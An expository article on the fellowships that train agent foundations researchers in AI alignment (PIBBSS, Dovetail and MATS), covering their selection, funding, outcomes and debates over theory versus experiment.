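# Training programmes for agent foundations research: PIBBSS, Dovetail and the MATS streams

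## What agent foundations research is and why it has its own training programmes

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research aimed at that problem. Researchers ask what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have a goal, and what happens when something optimises hard for a goal. The research developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and at first drew mainly on decision theory and logic. Most people in alignment instead do empirical work, which means running experiments on existing AI models.

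Few universities teach agent foundations, so newcomers mostly enter through short paid fellowships. PIBBSS, whose organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits researchers from other sciences. The researcher Alex Altair runs Dovetail, which is small and purely mathematical. MATS is much larger and pairs fellows with mentors, a few of whom work on agent foundations.

A typical question for the field is how stable an agent's goals are. An AI system that keeps learning after its release, or that can rewrite its own code, might keep its original goal because a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. Or its goal might drift as its concepts change, in which case the designers could infer little about the system a year later from what they checked at the start. An empirical researcher would train a current model further and measure how its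 behaviour shifts. A theorist wants definitions of "goal" and "stable" precise enough to prove when a goal survives, for agents in general, including ones nobody has built.

Altair listed that question in a comment under *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023), a written dialogue between the researchers Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott. He compared the field to climate science. People become climate scientists to reduce the harm from climate change, but day to day they study the climate as a physical system, and journals don't reject papers for having no clear use against warming. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair gave his reason for working without experiments: "I can't do experiments on powerful agents, because they don't exist." The lack of experiments makes the work hard to learn, because beginners mostly have to ask someone whether an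 idea works instead of running something to find out, as they could in machine learning.

### No ordinary way in

A student of number theory has departments, supervisors, textbooks and journals, but agent foundations could hardly have a textbook yet, because its research problem is to find the right formalism. One speaker in the 2023 dialogue thought that existing formalisms of agency were not much use for understanding the threats that worry alignment researchers. In a conversation about how scientific fields settle on their methods, Altair and Elizabeth note that people often call agent foundations "pre-paradigmatic".

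A newcomer reads for weeks or months before starting original work, and needs somebody to argue with. Mentors are scarce. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a MATS study (yams, Jones et al., 2024), also reported few job openings for purely theoretical safety research. Clem, who led the PIBBSS fellowship in 2024, said that the field lacks a publication venue devoted to basic research of this kind. A fellowship fills some of these gaps by providing a stipend, a mentor and a group of peers for a few months.

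### Should it become a normal academic field?

Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott agreed at the outset to take the value of agent foundations research as given. They asked how to strengthen the field, and in particular whether it should keep its idiosyncratic form or become more like ordinary academia.

The case for opening the field to more people is that few person-hours have gone into a mathematical theory of agency, so the lack of a good one is weak evidence that none exists. If many people with different expertise thought about the problem, a small fraction of them might find something fundamental. Gietelink Oldenziel was less impressed by academia as a model. He judged 90 to 95 per cent of academic science and engineering to be predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad, and credited progress to small groups that build up very specific knowledge over long periods. Outsiders can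 rarely tell what such a group has achieved. He advised thinking like a venture capitalist and backing a wide range of highly specific bets. He also conceded that many who claim deep expertise are frauds or wrong, which makes it harder to choose fellows.

The most concrete proposal in the dialogue was "Reverse MATS". In MATS, senior alignment researchers bring junior people into the field. In the reverse version, a junior alignment researcher could work as a research assistant to an experienced academic in a field such as complexity science or information theory, and together they would look for connections between that field and alignment. Plenty of junior people had read widely about alignment but had no mentor, and plenty of experienced researchers in these other fields had never thought about alignment. The junior partner would also save the senior one from basic mistakes. For instance,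 people in alignment take it as obvious that a trained model may not pursue what its training rewarded, but a newcomer could build a whole research agenda without noticing this.

Ammann and colleagues found several difficulties with the plan. Senior people don't answer open calls, so someone would have to approach them individually. No introductory text made the case in a way that an academic could use to justify a project. One speaker doubted that the scheme should centre on junior helpers and preferred workshops, retreats and a peer network. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that academics are won over by ideas rather than money, and that they must believe the problem is tractable, interesting and open to the methods they already have. The three ran out of time before settling anything.

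They had also worried about researchers who become absorbed in puzzles about agency and lose the link to AI risk. A commenter called aysja objected that, on the margin, the field needs more people puzzling about agency and fewer working backwards from a chosen goal in alignment, because nobody yet knows which concepts are the right ones. Aysja argued that concentrating on a few agreed problems would make everyone think alike, and that Shannon, Darwin and Faraday began with open-ended exploration and developed their theories later. These examples show that such work can succeed, but not how often it fails. The disagreement affects how a fellowship is run. A programme that agrees with aysja will choose curious people and leave them alone, while one that worries about losing the link to AI risk will ask every fellow early on what the project has to do with alignment.

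### Connectors and Iterators

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people across AI safety about whom they wanted to hire. From the answers yams and colleagues drew up a small typology. A Connector links new theory to experiment and sometimes starts a new line of research. An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who advances an existing agenda step by step. (A third type, the Amplifier, is a manager or communicator with enough technical background to be useful.)

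Almost everyone wanted Iterators. A small organisation usually forms around one Connector's vision and has little use for another Connector. Iterators are easier to identify, quicker to train and able to contribute early. A Connector first has to learn many conceptual models, then refine ideas in long arguments with busy experts. Most people trained in agent foundations are closer to Connectors than to Iterators, but the purest theorists don't fit even the Connector description, because a typical Connector can still design and run an experiment.

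In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd (2024), who helps to run MATS, thought the ideal training for a Connector would last 12 to 24 months. But MATS at the time offered ten weeks with an optional four-month extension, and it chose fellows more for their fit with established mentors than for their own research ideas. Kidd gives no data for his figure, but it fits what the interviewees said about how slowly Connectors mature.

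Demand may be shifting towards Connectors. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025, technical organisations still preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experimental work. These expectations may not lead to hiring, and MATS told a reader that it had not formally assessed how the 2024 findings held up.

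### Who pays for theory

Kidd observed in 2024 that the main funders of technical AI safety had turned towards applied research or basic research with a use in governance, and that the large funders were moving away from agent foundations.

The funders whom yams and colleagues interviewed saw no shortage of talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals on the few directions that already looked promising and fewer speculative new agendas. Kidd, a sympathetic donor, admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative work and would rather defer to experts. Some of the doubt came from inside the field. Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, replied to Kidd that she had seen many compelling lines of theoretical work produce nothing tangible because they had no contact with experiments to guide them.

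An anonymous critic of Altair's 2025 essay asked more bluntly why anyone in AI safety should fund agent foundations if it is a branch of mathematics that need not help with AI risk. The critic argued that a theory of agency can already be tested on humans and current AI models, and that one that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about future machines. The critic added that most pure mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions. In reply, aysja listed concepts that came from first-principles thinking, including Turing machines and information theory, and noted that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answered that such theories succeeded only after experiments had corrected them. That is truer of physics than of Turing's definition of computation, which did not come from experiments. But the critic had already allowed that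 computation might be a lucky exception, and nobody yet knows whether agency is like computation in this respect.

MIRI's withdrawal from agent foundations damaged the field more than any critic did. MIRI (2024) says that it focused on agent foundations from 2013, then turned in 2017 to more engineering-heavy alignment research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this later push had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications first, in the hope of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) announced in its newsletter that the Agent Foundations team parted ways with the organisation at the end of June 2024. The stated reason was that Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. Abram Demski, one of the researchers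 who lost their jobs, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month, had no grant yet and had opened a Patreon page.

Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart dissented from the new priorities, arguing in the strategy update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. A reader of the MIRI newsletter asked what a pause in AI development would be for if nobody used the extra time to work on the problems that made it necessary. Soares and Yudkowsky hold that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to their smarter successors. The reader pointed out that those successors would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

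MIRI, which now ranks research below policy, still attracts large donations. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, then $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together roughly tripled its reserves.

Funding for AI safety as a whole is growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy) funding will rise from $400 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy's from $60 million to $350 million. These totals don't show how much goes to theory. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and the funders that an unknown theorist can apply to directly are far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects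 to give about $30 million, slightly less than the year before. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, stands at about $3 million and warns of delays while it reorganises. Lightcone Commons, a new funder, plans to give $20 million.

Government money has helped a little. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from its £27 million Alignment Project, which deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. In 2026, members of the institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, founded Resolution, a large nonprofit focused on theory. Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation* gives a first fundraising target of $100 million to $150 million and lists agent foundations among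 the nonprofit's areas of interest. But Resolution does not plan to take on people who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders worry that competing for the few experienced researchers could make things worse for those early in their careers.

### Training theorists when machines prove theorems

Avigad writes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI can prove research-level theorems, both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal proofs. Training human theorists may still be worthwhile, because models don't yet match the best human researchers' judgement in choosing good definitions. The founders of Resolution, which is betting heavily on automated research, suggest that this may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn it through long experience and intensive mentorship. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, similarly told The Washington Post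 in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that mathematicians may put more emphasis on setting research directions and creating definitions. Agent foundations still has no agreed definition of a goal, so it has plenty of this work left. Resolution's founders also accept that machines could acquire the same judgement, so the human advantage may not last.

The harder objection is that someone who starts a two-year apprenticeship today might finish too late to matter. In late 2023, the median forecast among most of MIRI's researchers was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, and Resolution's founders now think superintelligence may arrive within the next few years.

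In the discussion under his post, Kidd named two situations in which agent foundations would still be most useful. AI progress might stall, or governments might halt work on superintelligence while weaker AI systems worked on the alignment problem. In the second case, existing theory would help human overseers judge what those systems produced. A commenter found this second argument the most persuasive one but doubted that it justified starting now, because if a moratorium would bring extra years, researchers could wait until then to begin projects that are slow to produce results. However, training also takes time. Kidd estimated that if a pause began without theorists, it would take the first year or two to train them.

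### How to judge a programme

Research output, such as papers, proofs and essays, is the easiest measure to collect, but it is a poor guide to quality after only a few months. According to yams and colleagues, putting too much weight on a Connector's short-term output harms their development. The organisations that MATS interviewed in 2025 said that three-month projects were often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

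Retention, the share of former fellows still working in AI safety, takes longer to measure and depends heavily on the job market. It can also overstate how many fellows stay in theory, because a fellow who leaves agent foundations for an engineering job on an AI company's safety team counts as retained.

Donors most want to know a programme's counterfactual impact, which is the difference it made compared with what its fellows would have done without it. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows are still in the field three years later. The programme added ten people if 70 of them would have been there anyway, but fifty if only 30 would have, so the retention figure alone doesn't show its impact. Good selection makes this impact harder to measure, and yams and colleagues acknowledge that MATS prefers applicants who are already "90 percent of the way there". Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly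 missed a place would help, but a fellowship with a dozen places provides very few such comparisons, and some of the rejected applicants will have gone to another fellowship.

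## The PIBBSS fellowship: recruiting researchers from other sciences

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Nora Ammann co-founded it in 2021, and its summer fellowship first ran in 2022. The founders expected that people who study brains, ant colonies, markets or legal systems would already know things about intelligent behaviour that alignment researchers could use.

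Lucas Teixeira, the research director in 2024, wrote under *Why I funded PIBBSS* that researchers can learn about future machines by studying existing physical stand-ins, such as brains and large language models. A language model is arguably the closer stand-in, but he thought researchers go wrong when they forget that it is only a stand-in. The founders were also wary of mixing disciplines for its own sake, and wanted fellows to watch for ways natural systems differ from AI.

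PIBBSS brings scientists into alignment for three months, each with an alignment researcher as mentor. The "Reverse MATS" proposal would have done the opposite, sending junior alignment researchers to work for experienced scientists.

### How the programme works

Most fellows have a doctorate or are close to finishing one. In 2022, 121 people applied, about 60 completed a work task, about 40 had an interview and 20 received places. They included philosophers, physicists, neuroscientists, biologists and economists. Only four had encountered AI risk at a technical level before, so the organisers ran a six-week reading group before the fellowship began. Each fellow received $3,000 a month.

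Dušan Nešić, who handled operations, explained the selection process in a reply to Kidd. Board members, former fellows and past mentors read CVs and letters, then set applicants a trial task that includes writing a research proposal. Interviews and matching with mentors follow. Clem, the 2024 fellowship lead, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS should publish more about how it chooses people and projects.

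In 2023 all 18 fellows spent the second half of the programme together in Prague. There were 11 mentors, and a few fellows worked without one because the organisers liked their plans and trusted them to work alone. The organisers thought working without a mentor went well for these fellows, and it eases the shortage of mentors. The 2024 fellowship moved to London, where 12 fellows worked for the full three months in an office shared with other AI safety researchers.

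### What the organisers and mentors reported

After the first year, the organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual impact on 12. Many of those 12 had known little or nothing about AI risk and probably would not have encountered the subject that summer otherwise, but the organisers said it was too early to tell who would stay in the field. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative.

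The organisers were most disappointed that fellows wrote up too little of their progress. They suspected that academic incentives were partly to blame, since fellows tended to aim for something like a journal article when a forum post would have drawn criticism sooner.

In 2023 PIBBSS asked each fellow for three reports, at the start, middle and end, covering the research goal, the plan, how the work might reduce risk and how it might fail. The programme finished with a public symposium. In their review of that year, Nora Ammann and Dusan Nešić (2024) were considerably more excited about the research than they had been in 2022, and noted that fellows had about three more years of research experience on average. Their project list marks only one fellow as having submitted no written work. But their evidence of quality is mostly quotes from anonymous fellows and mentors, and they give no count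 to compare with the "6 to 10" of the year before. One mentor, a longstanding alignment researcher, gave a fellow a 20 per cent chance of surpassing everyone else in the field.

In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or above, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. One called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", which is modest praise but easier to interpret than the 20 per cent forecast.

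Every judge in these reviews had either run the programme or supervised the work. Mentors understand the research better than most outsiders, but they also help choose their fellows and have a stake in how the projects turn out. There were only eight scores, so one mentor changing a 7 to a 6 would lower the share of good ratings from 75 to 63 per cent.

### How much of it was agent foundations?

The published lists give every fellow's project for 2023 and 2024. The table counts a fellow under agent foundations if their main project sought a definition, theorem or conceptual account of agency, goals, decisions or abstraction that does not depend on a particular kind of AI system.

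| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 8 | 2 |
| AI models, machine learning and simulated agents | 7 | 9 |
| Law, misuse, ethics and journalism | 3 | 1 |
| All fellows | 18 | 12 |

Tom Ringstrom's mathematical model of deception and Urte Laukaityte's study of memory in artificial systems count as agent foundations here, though a stricter reader would leave them out. Nadine Spychala's work on measures of emergence (when a whole has properties that its parts lack) counts under AI models, but it is fairly general and could count as agent foundations. If all three moved, the drop in agent foundations would be much smaller, from 6 of 18 to 3 of 12. The organisers' own sorting for 2022 put about 5 of 20 fellows in agent foundations. On any of these counts, most PIBBSS fellows were working on something else. Matthew Lutz, for example, drew on his research on army ants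 to ask what groups of language models might do that single models can't, and Gabriel Weil worked out how liability law could make AI companies pay for the risks they create.

Cecilia Wood, one of the theorists, worked on a version of the question about stable goals. She asked whether a mild optimiser that can modify its own utility function would stay mild. A mild optimiser might, for example, pick at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one. Making an agent mild adds little safety if it would then rewrite itself into a maximiser.

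Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory. Suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin and asks you for £100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she gives you £10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying looks like a loss, but before the toss, a policy of paying is worth £4,950 on average (half of £10,000 minus half of £100). An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best before it learned the result, so it pays even after seeing tails.

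Soto studied the harder case where the agent is uncertain about logic or mathematics. For example, a distant digit of pi can replace the coin, with a payout if the digit is even. The agent could calculate the digit, so it isn't clear how much it should calculate before fixing its policy. Soto listed several properties a good procedure should have and mapped which of them conflict. His final algorithm has many of these properties but lacks some important ones.

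In 2024 Magdalena Wache wrote up a formal treatment of factored space models, which describe how causes work across levels of description, such as a gas's temperature and the motion of its molecules. The models represent each possible state of the world as a combination of independent factors, and each variable depends on some of those factors. If the factors are two coin tosses, whether the first coin lands heads depends on one factor, and whether the coins match depends on both. These two facts are statistically independent if the coins are fair, but a bias in the second coin would link them. The theory separates this accidental independence from independence that holds whatever the probabilities are.

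The first-year review suggests that agent foundations suits PIBBSS fellows rather well. Projects in agent foundations and the related study of complex systems and minds made progress most consistently, because philosophers and physicists already share much of the vocabulary. Applying ideas from evolutionary biology to machine learning was harder, and most of those who managed it already knew some machine learning. The organisers said the theoretical projects would help with safety only indirectly. By 2024 the fellowship had moved towards current AI models.

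### The dispute over theory and feedback

Kidd had noticed the change in direction. His $25,000 grant in 2024 was the minimum the project needed to be funded, and he published his doubts along with his reasons. He valued PIBBSS for supporting basic research that would matter most if alignment turns out harder than he expects, and wrote that "the AI safety ecosystem needs a home for 'weird ideas'." AI companies and MATS already cover other approaches, so he thought it would be a mistake for PIBBSS to turn to mainstream interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model), even if that made money easier to raise.

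Ammann replied that the change was deliberate. After two years she had not been entirely happy with the concrete research, and she thought closer contact with experiments would improve it. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas at a very early stage and develop them until they made testable predictions about a real system. She favoured having 10 to 15 per cent of fellows in empirical machine learning, and said she would start to worry above 20 per cent. In 2024, at least three of the twelve fellows (25 per cent) ran experiments on language models.

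An interpretability researcher who had mentored for PIBBSS defended a share of 10 to 20 per cent. Programmes that pick the most competent tenth of applicants usually miss some of the most unusual ones, so PIBBSS can bring people into interpretability whom MATS would reject. The mentor had also seen theorists and experimenters learn from each other at the retreat.

Teixeira went further than Ammann. He preferred quick experiments on present-day AI to the usual route in agent foundations, which goes from philosophy to mathematics and then to engineering. But he didn't think the fellowship should be limited to the work he preferred, and he saw a case for hosting more theory after MIRI's withdrawal.

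Adam Scholl objected to the emphasis on speed. He accepted that most work that founded a new science had some empirical feedback, but said it often looked nothing like the normal science of its day. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying they depended on "immediate feedback loops" with current systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit such people now. Teixeira said it would, and that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the industrial technology around them. He said he was really arguing against the view that long philosophical work must come before any contact with experiment.

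Scholl could accept most of that answer, since learning from steam engines is quite different from running an experiment every week. The remaining disagreement is about who gets a place. Teixeira explained that PIBBSS's affiliate programme, which supports established researchers for longer periods, follows the staff's research tastes fairly closely. The summer fellowship takes more risks, but mentors have the final say, so a young Darwin would need to find a mentor who wanted to work with him.

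Kidd's worry has largely come true for the organisation's own research. In early 2026, *Principles of Intelligence is hiring* advertised for engineers and scientists to join an "Ambitious Mech Interp" division that was rushing to finish papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The fellowship is broader and still invites linguists, ecologists and political theorists to apply.

### Where the fellows went

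The Long-Term Future Fund granted $305,000 for the first fellowship (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the grant, was impressed by the mentors who had signed up but feared that fellows with little background in AI safety might not stay in the field. The fund made the grant partly to find out whether they would.

Both Kidd and Ammann pointed to Adam Shai as a success. Shai's interpretability work applies computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an observer has to remember about a process's past to predict its future. He later co-founded Simplex, a research organisation built around this approach. But he came to PIBBSS as an affiliate, not a summer fellow, and Ammann noted that his ideas were already relatively mature. His case is therefore better evidence for funding established researchers than for the fellowship.

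An unofficial copy of the home page of Principles of Intelligence quotes several former fellows and gives their present jobs. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience to alignment and is a researcher at Anthropic. Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow, is an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina. Weil, who credits the fellowship with his start in AI safety, teaches law at Touro University and has a post at the Institute for Law & AI. Eleni Angelou, from the 2023 cohort, went on to a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Agustín Martinez Suñé, a computer scientist from the 2024 cohort, is a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, and the organisers say the offer came directly from the fellowship. The organisation chose which fellows to feature, but these examples show that some stay in AI safety. Most of those featured work outside agent foundations.

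In *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026), the organisation counts more than 73 former fellows who now work for governments, universities or AI safety labs, or do research independently. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total, and a later one would add about 20, so 73 is roughly the number of fellows who had finished by the end of 2025. Most fellows came from universities, so the count could include some who simply returned to their old departments.

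The only outside count is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, 31 of them from PIBBSS. Five of the 31 had done another AI safety fellowship before PIBBSS and three did one afterwards, which is close to the average across the nine fellowships.

Clay also estimated that about 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety, though he calls the result directional. The figure pools all nine programmes, with MATS alone supplying a third of the profiles, and he gives no separate figure for PIBBSS. He found only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it. When a reader asked how he had defined work in AI safety, Clay said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

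### Who paid

Open Philanthropy began supporting the fellowship in March 2023 and lists an early grant of $239,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added about $186,000 later that year, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of PIBBSS*. The funders in 2024 were SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. Money was still short that year, so the organisers cancelled the closing retreat.

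Funding then grew quickly. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants totalling $1,686,290 that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2025. Open Philanthropy classed them as capacity building, meaning it was paying to bring academics into the field. This may be why PIBBSS could grow while large funders were losing interest in theory.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, but $994,000 of that is a pledge to match donations that PIBBSS raises from others. The fund's evaluators also disagreed sharply, with those in its "Freedom" track recommending $1,002,000 and those in its main track only $12,000.

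Some funding is reserved for particular subjects. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, funds a track on risks from many AI systems interacting, which it describes in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. In that track, Aron Vallinder studied whether norms of cooperation evolve among language models that play economic games. A theorist without such a sponsor has to compete for the general funds.

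### The programmes in 2026

The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship keeps the old name. The 2026 summer programme in London offered $4,000 a month and help with housing, according to *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) with upcoming deadlines*. The first winter fellowship, for about 20 researchers, runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It pays $3,000 a month and covers accommodation, workday meals and a return flight.

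PrincInt has also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. Two years is the longest Kidd thought a Connector needs. The posts are in the mathematics of interpretability, including methods borrowed from statistical physics, so they would not suit someone who works only on the theory of agency.

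Agent foundations has a clearer place in PIBBSS's joint venture with Iliad, an organisation for mathematical research on alignment. The two first ran a six-week residency for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* explains how the residency became two programmes in London. The Iliad Intensive is a month-long course, offered in April, June and August 2026, that covers agent foundations, learning theory, interpretability and methods for supervising AI systems. The Iliad Fellowship, run with PrincInt, provided three months of mentored research from June to August.

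Iliad looks for people at the level of a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, but the fellowship doesn't require the degree. Strong students on the Intensive can go on to the fellowship, so mentors can see how someone works before taking them on. Iliad has also published the curriculum, so people who don't get a place can study the same material.

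## Dovetail: a small fellowship in purely mathematical research

Dovetail grew out of a project that Alex Altair led in early 2024 at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which newcomers join a small team under a research lead. Altair had more problems than he could work on alone and wanted to see whether he could hand some to others. In September 2024 he advertised a paid version, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). He had been a fellow at MIRI and in MATS, and had dropped out of college twice, according to Dovetail's *Contributors* page. He described his mathematical ability as that of a second-year graduate student.

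In *Our research agenda*, Dovetail says it aims to make arguments about AI risk precise enough to prove. People who expect powerful AI to endanger humanity rely on conceptual arguments, which give little guidance beyond not building it and have left many machine learning engineers unconvinced. If parts of these arguments became theorems, developers would know better what to avoid, and regulation would be easier to justify. The group also hopes to find general properties that separate safe designs from dangerous ones, such as how strongly a system optimises. It is betting that mathematics can reveal these properties without experiments on current models, and that the conclusions will apply to the systems companies build. The second bet looks riskier, because a theorem about an idealised agent is only useful if its assumptions roughly hold for a real one.

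Much of the work concerns what Altair calls the agent structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with something inside it that works as a model of the world. The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, which could list a good response to every situation without containing anything resembling a model or a plan. But the table grows with the number of situations, while a program that works out the responses can stay short. Theorists therefore look for "selection theorems", proofs that any agent that passes a certain test must have a certain internal property.

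### The first round

Altair published the first round's figures in early 2025, in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Fourteen people applied, and he interviewed four and accepted three. A collaborator from the camp, apparently Alfred Harwood, who had a doctorate in physics, became the fourth fellow. The others were two undergraduates, one at Harvard and one at the University of São Paulo, and a master's student at Imperial College London. Altair turned some applicants down because their mathematics was too weak or their interests were too far from his, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. Some seemed to be applying to anything vaguely related to AI.

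The LTFF grant was $60,000. Altair paid $25 an hour, and by mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 on roughly 1,000 hours of research. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he had planned for, so he could afford to extend the three-month fellowship by four months. He also looked into paying contractors to write two classic theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but it was too expensive. AI can now write such proofs, so the job would probably cost much less today.

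By then the fellows had written four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, all for the web forum LessWrong. They had written no papers. Dovetail's *Our Writings* summarises several of the group's posts on the Good Regulator Theorem. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that anything good at regulating a system must be a model of it, though people still dispute whether they proved this. Members of Dovetail explained the original theorem and proved a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment.

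### Why there were no papers

Altair's main explanation was that the fellows had no results to publish yet. The camp team had spent most of its three months learning the ideas, and the paid fellows had done much the same. He knew that projects at AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS did produce papers, but thought most of those were experimental. A team can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write up even a disappointing result in three months. In other cases an experienced leader had smaller projects ready to give out.

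He also blamed himself. "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result," he wrote, and he could not keep up with the technical details of four projects at once. He had let the fellows choose what interested them, so all four worked on different things and could help one another less. He had also encouraged them to write explainers because writing one is a good way to learn a subject, but explainers take time.

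The contrast with experimental work doesn't explain everything. Magdalena Wache's work on factored space models, from the 2024 PIBBSS cohort, was pure theory, and Dovetail's fellows read a paper on these models together. But an earlier form of that theory, called finite factored sets, already existed, whereas Altair's fellows often had to begin by turning an informal idea into a mathematical question. That difference and Altair's inexperience as a supervisor may together matter as much as the lack of experiments.

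His estimates of how long newcomers need are inconsistent. In the 2024 advertisement he estimated six weeks, based on the camp. After the first round he wrote that it "still takes about three months to on-board people". Later advertisements again gave six weeks, but only as the time fellows need to get a sense of how the main concepts relate to the research problems. Perhaps newcomers can follow a discussion after six weeks but need three months to contribute to one. All these figures are one leader's impressions of a few people, and nobody has measured onboarding time more carefully.

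### Public money

In 2025 Dovetail won a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), offered between £10,000 and £500,000 for projects lasting up to two years. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2025) page lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, as one of 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000, but doesn't give individual amounts. The field is small, and the same page shows two links to PIBBSS. Another grant went to Agustín Martinez Suñé, a former PIBBSS fellow, and PIBBSS's co-founder Nora Ammann was on the team running the programme.

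ARIA's case for funding this kind of work is that testing alone won't be reliable enough to certify advanced AI, which may exploit situations that people have never experienced or cannot understand. ARIA considers mathematical proof an underexplored alternative. The call invited formal theories of AI training or internal representations, and efforts to build a research community. It favoured speculative ideas that would be unlikely to go ahead without ARIA, and put motivation above a strong CV. Dovetail fits that description, although it says it is not currently pursuing "provably safe" AI or software verification, two of ARIA's main interests in this area.

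The terms changed a good deal between rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | LTFF | ARIA | ARIA |
| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, pro rata | £62,400 a year, pro rata (£30 an hour) |
| Length | 3 months, then 4 more | 10 weeks, up to a year for some | 10 weeks, longer only if funds allow |
| Location | Anywhere | UK preferred | UK residents only |

Altair and Harwood co-lead the group. For the 2025 round, Dovetail (2025) asked for people ready to start research at the level of graduate mathematics, from keen undergraduates to postdocs. Applicants had a 20-minute conversation and then an hour-long interview to find possible projects. Those who advanced were paid £200 to spend six to ten hours on a research proposal, which they discussed in a final interview. The proposal tests applicants on one of the hardest parts of the job, finding a question precise enough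 to work on.

In the 2026 round a full-time fellow could earn £12,000 over ten weeks, up from about £6,900 the year before. Dovetail (2026) said its funding required fellows to live in the UK and finish by mid-August. The group estimated that fellows needed six weeks to get up to speed, which left about four of the ten weeks for research. The advertisement also linked to one-page descriptions of well-defined problems, which should help with the difficulty the first fellows had. A notice from the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) invited strong mathematicians to apply, with or without experience of AI safety. In the first round Dovetail had favoured people who already cared about agent foundations, so a fellow recruited through the Oxford notice is more likely to be someone the field would otherwise have missed.

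Dalrymple (2023) set out the funding area in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. In August 2026 ARIA merged it into a new one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

### A theorem about world models

One project Dovetail suggested in 2025 was to improve on a theorem from Google DeepMind. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment. Their model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, which is enough to simulate the environment. This is a stronger requirement than in Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, where a regulator that takes the same action in every state can count as a model.

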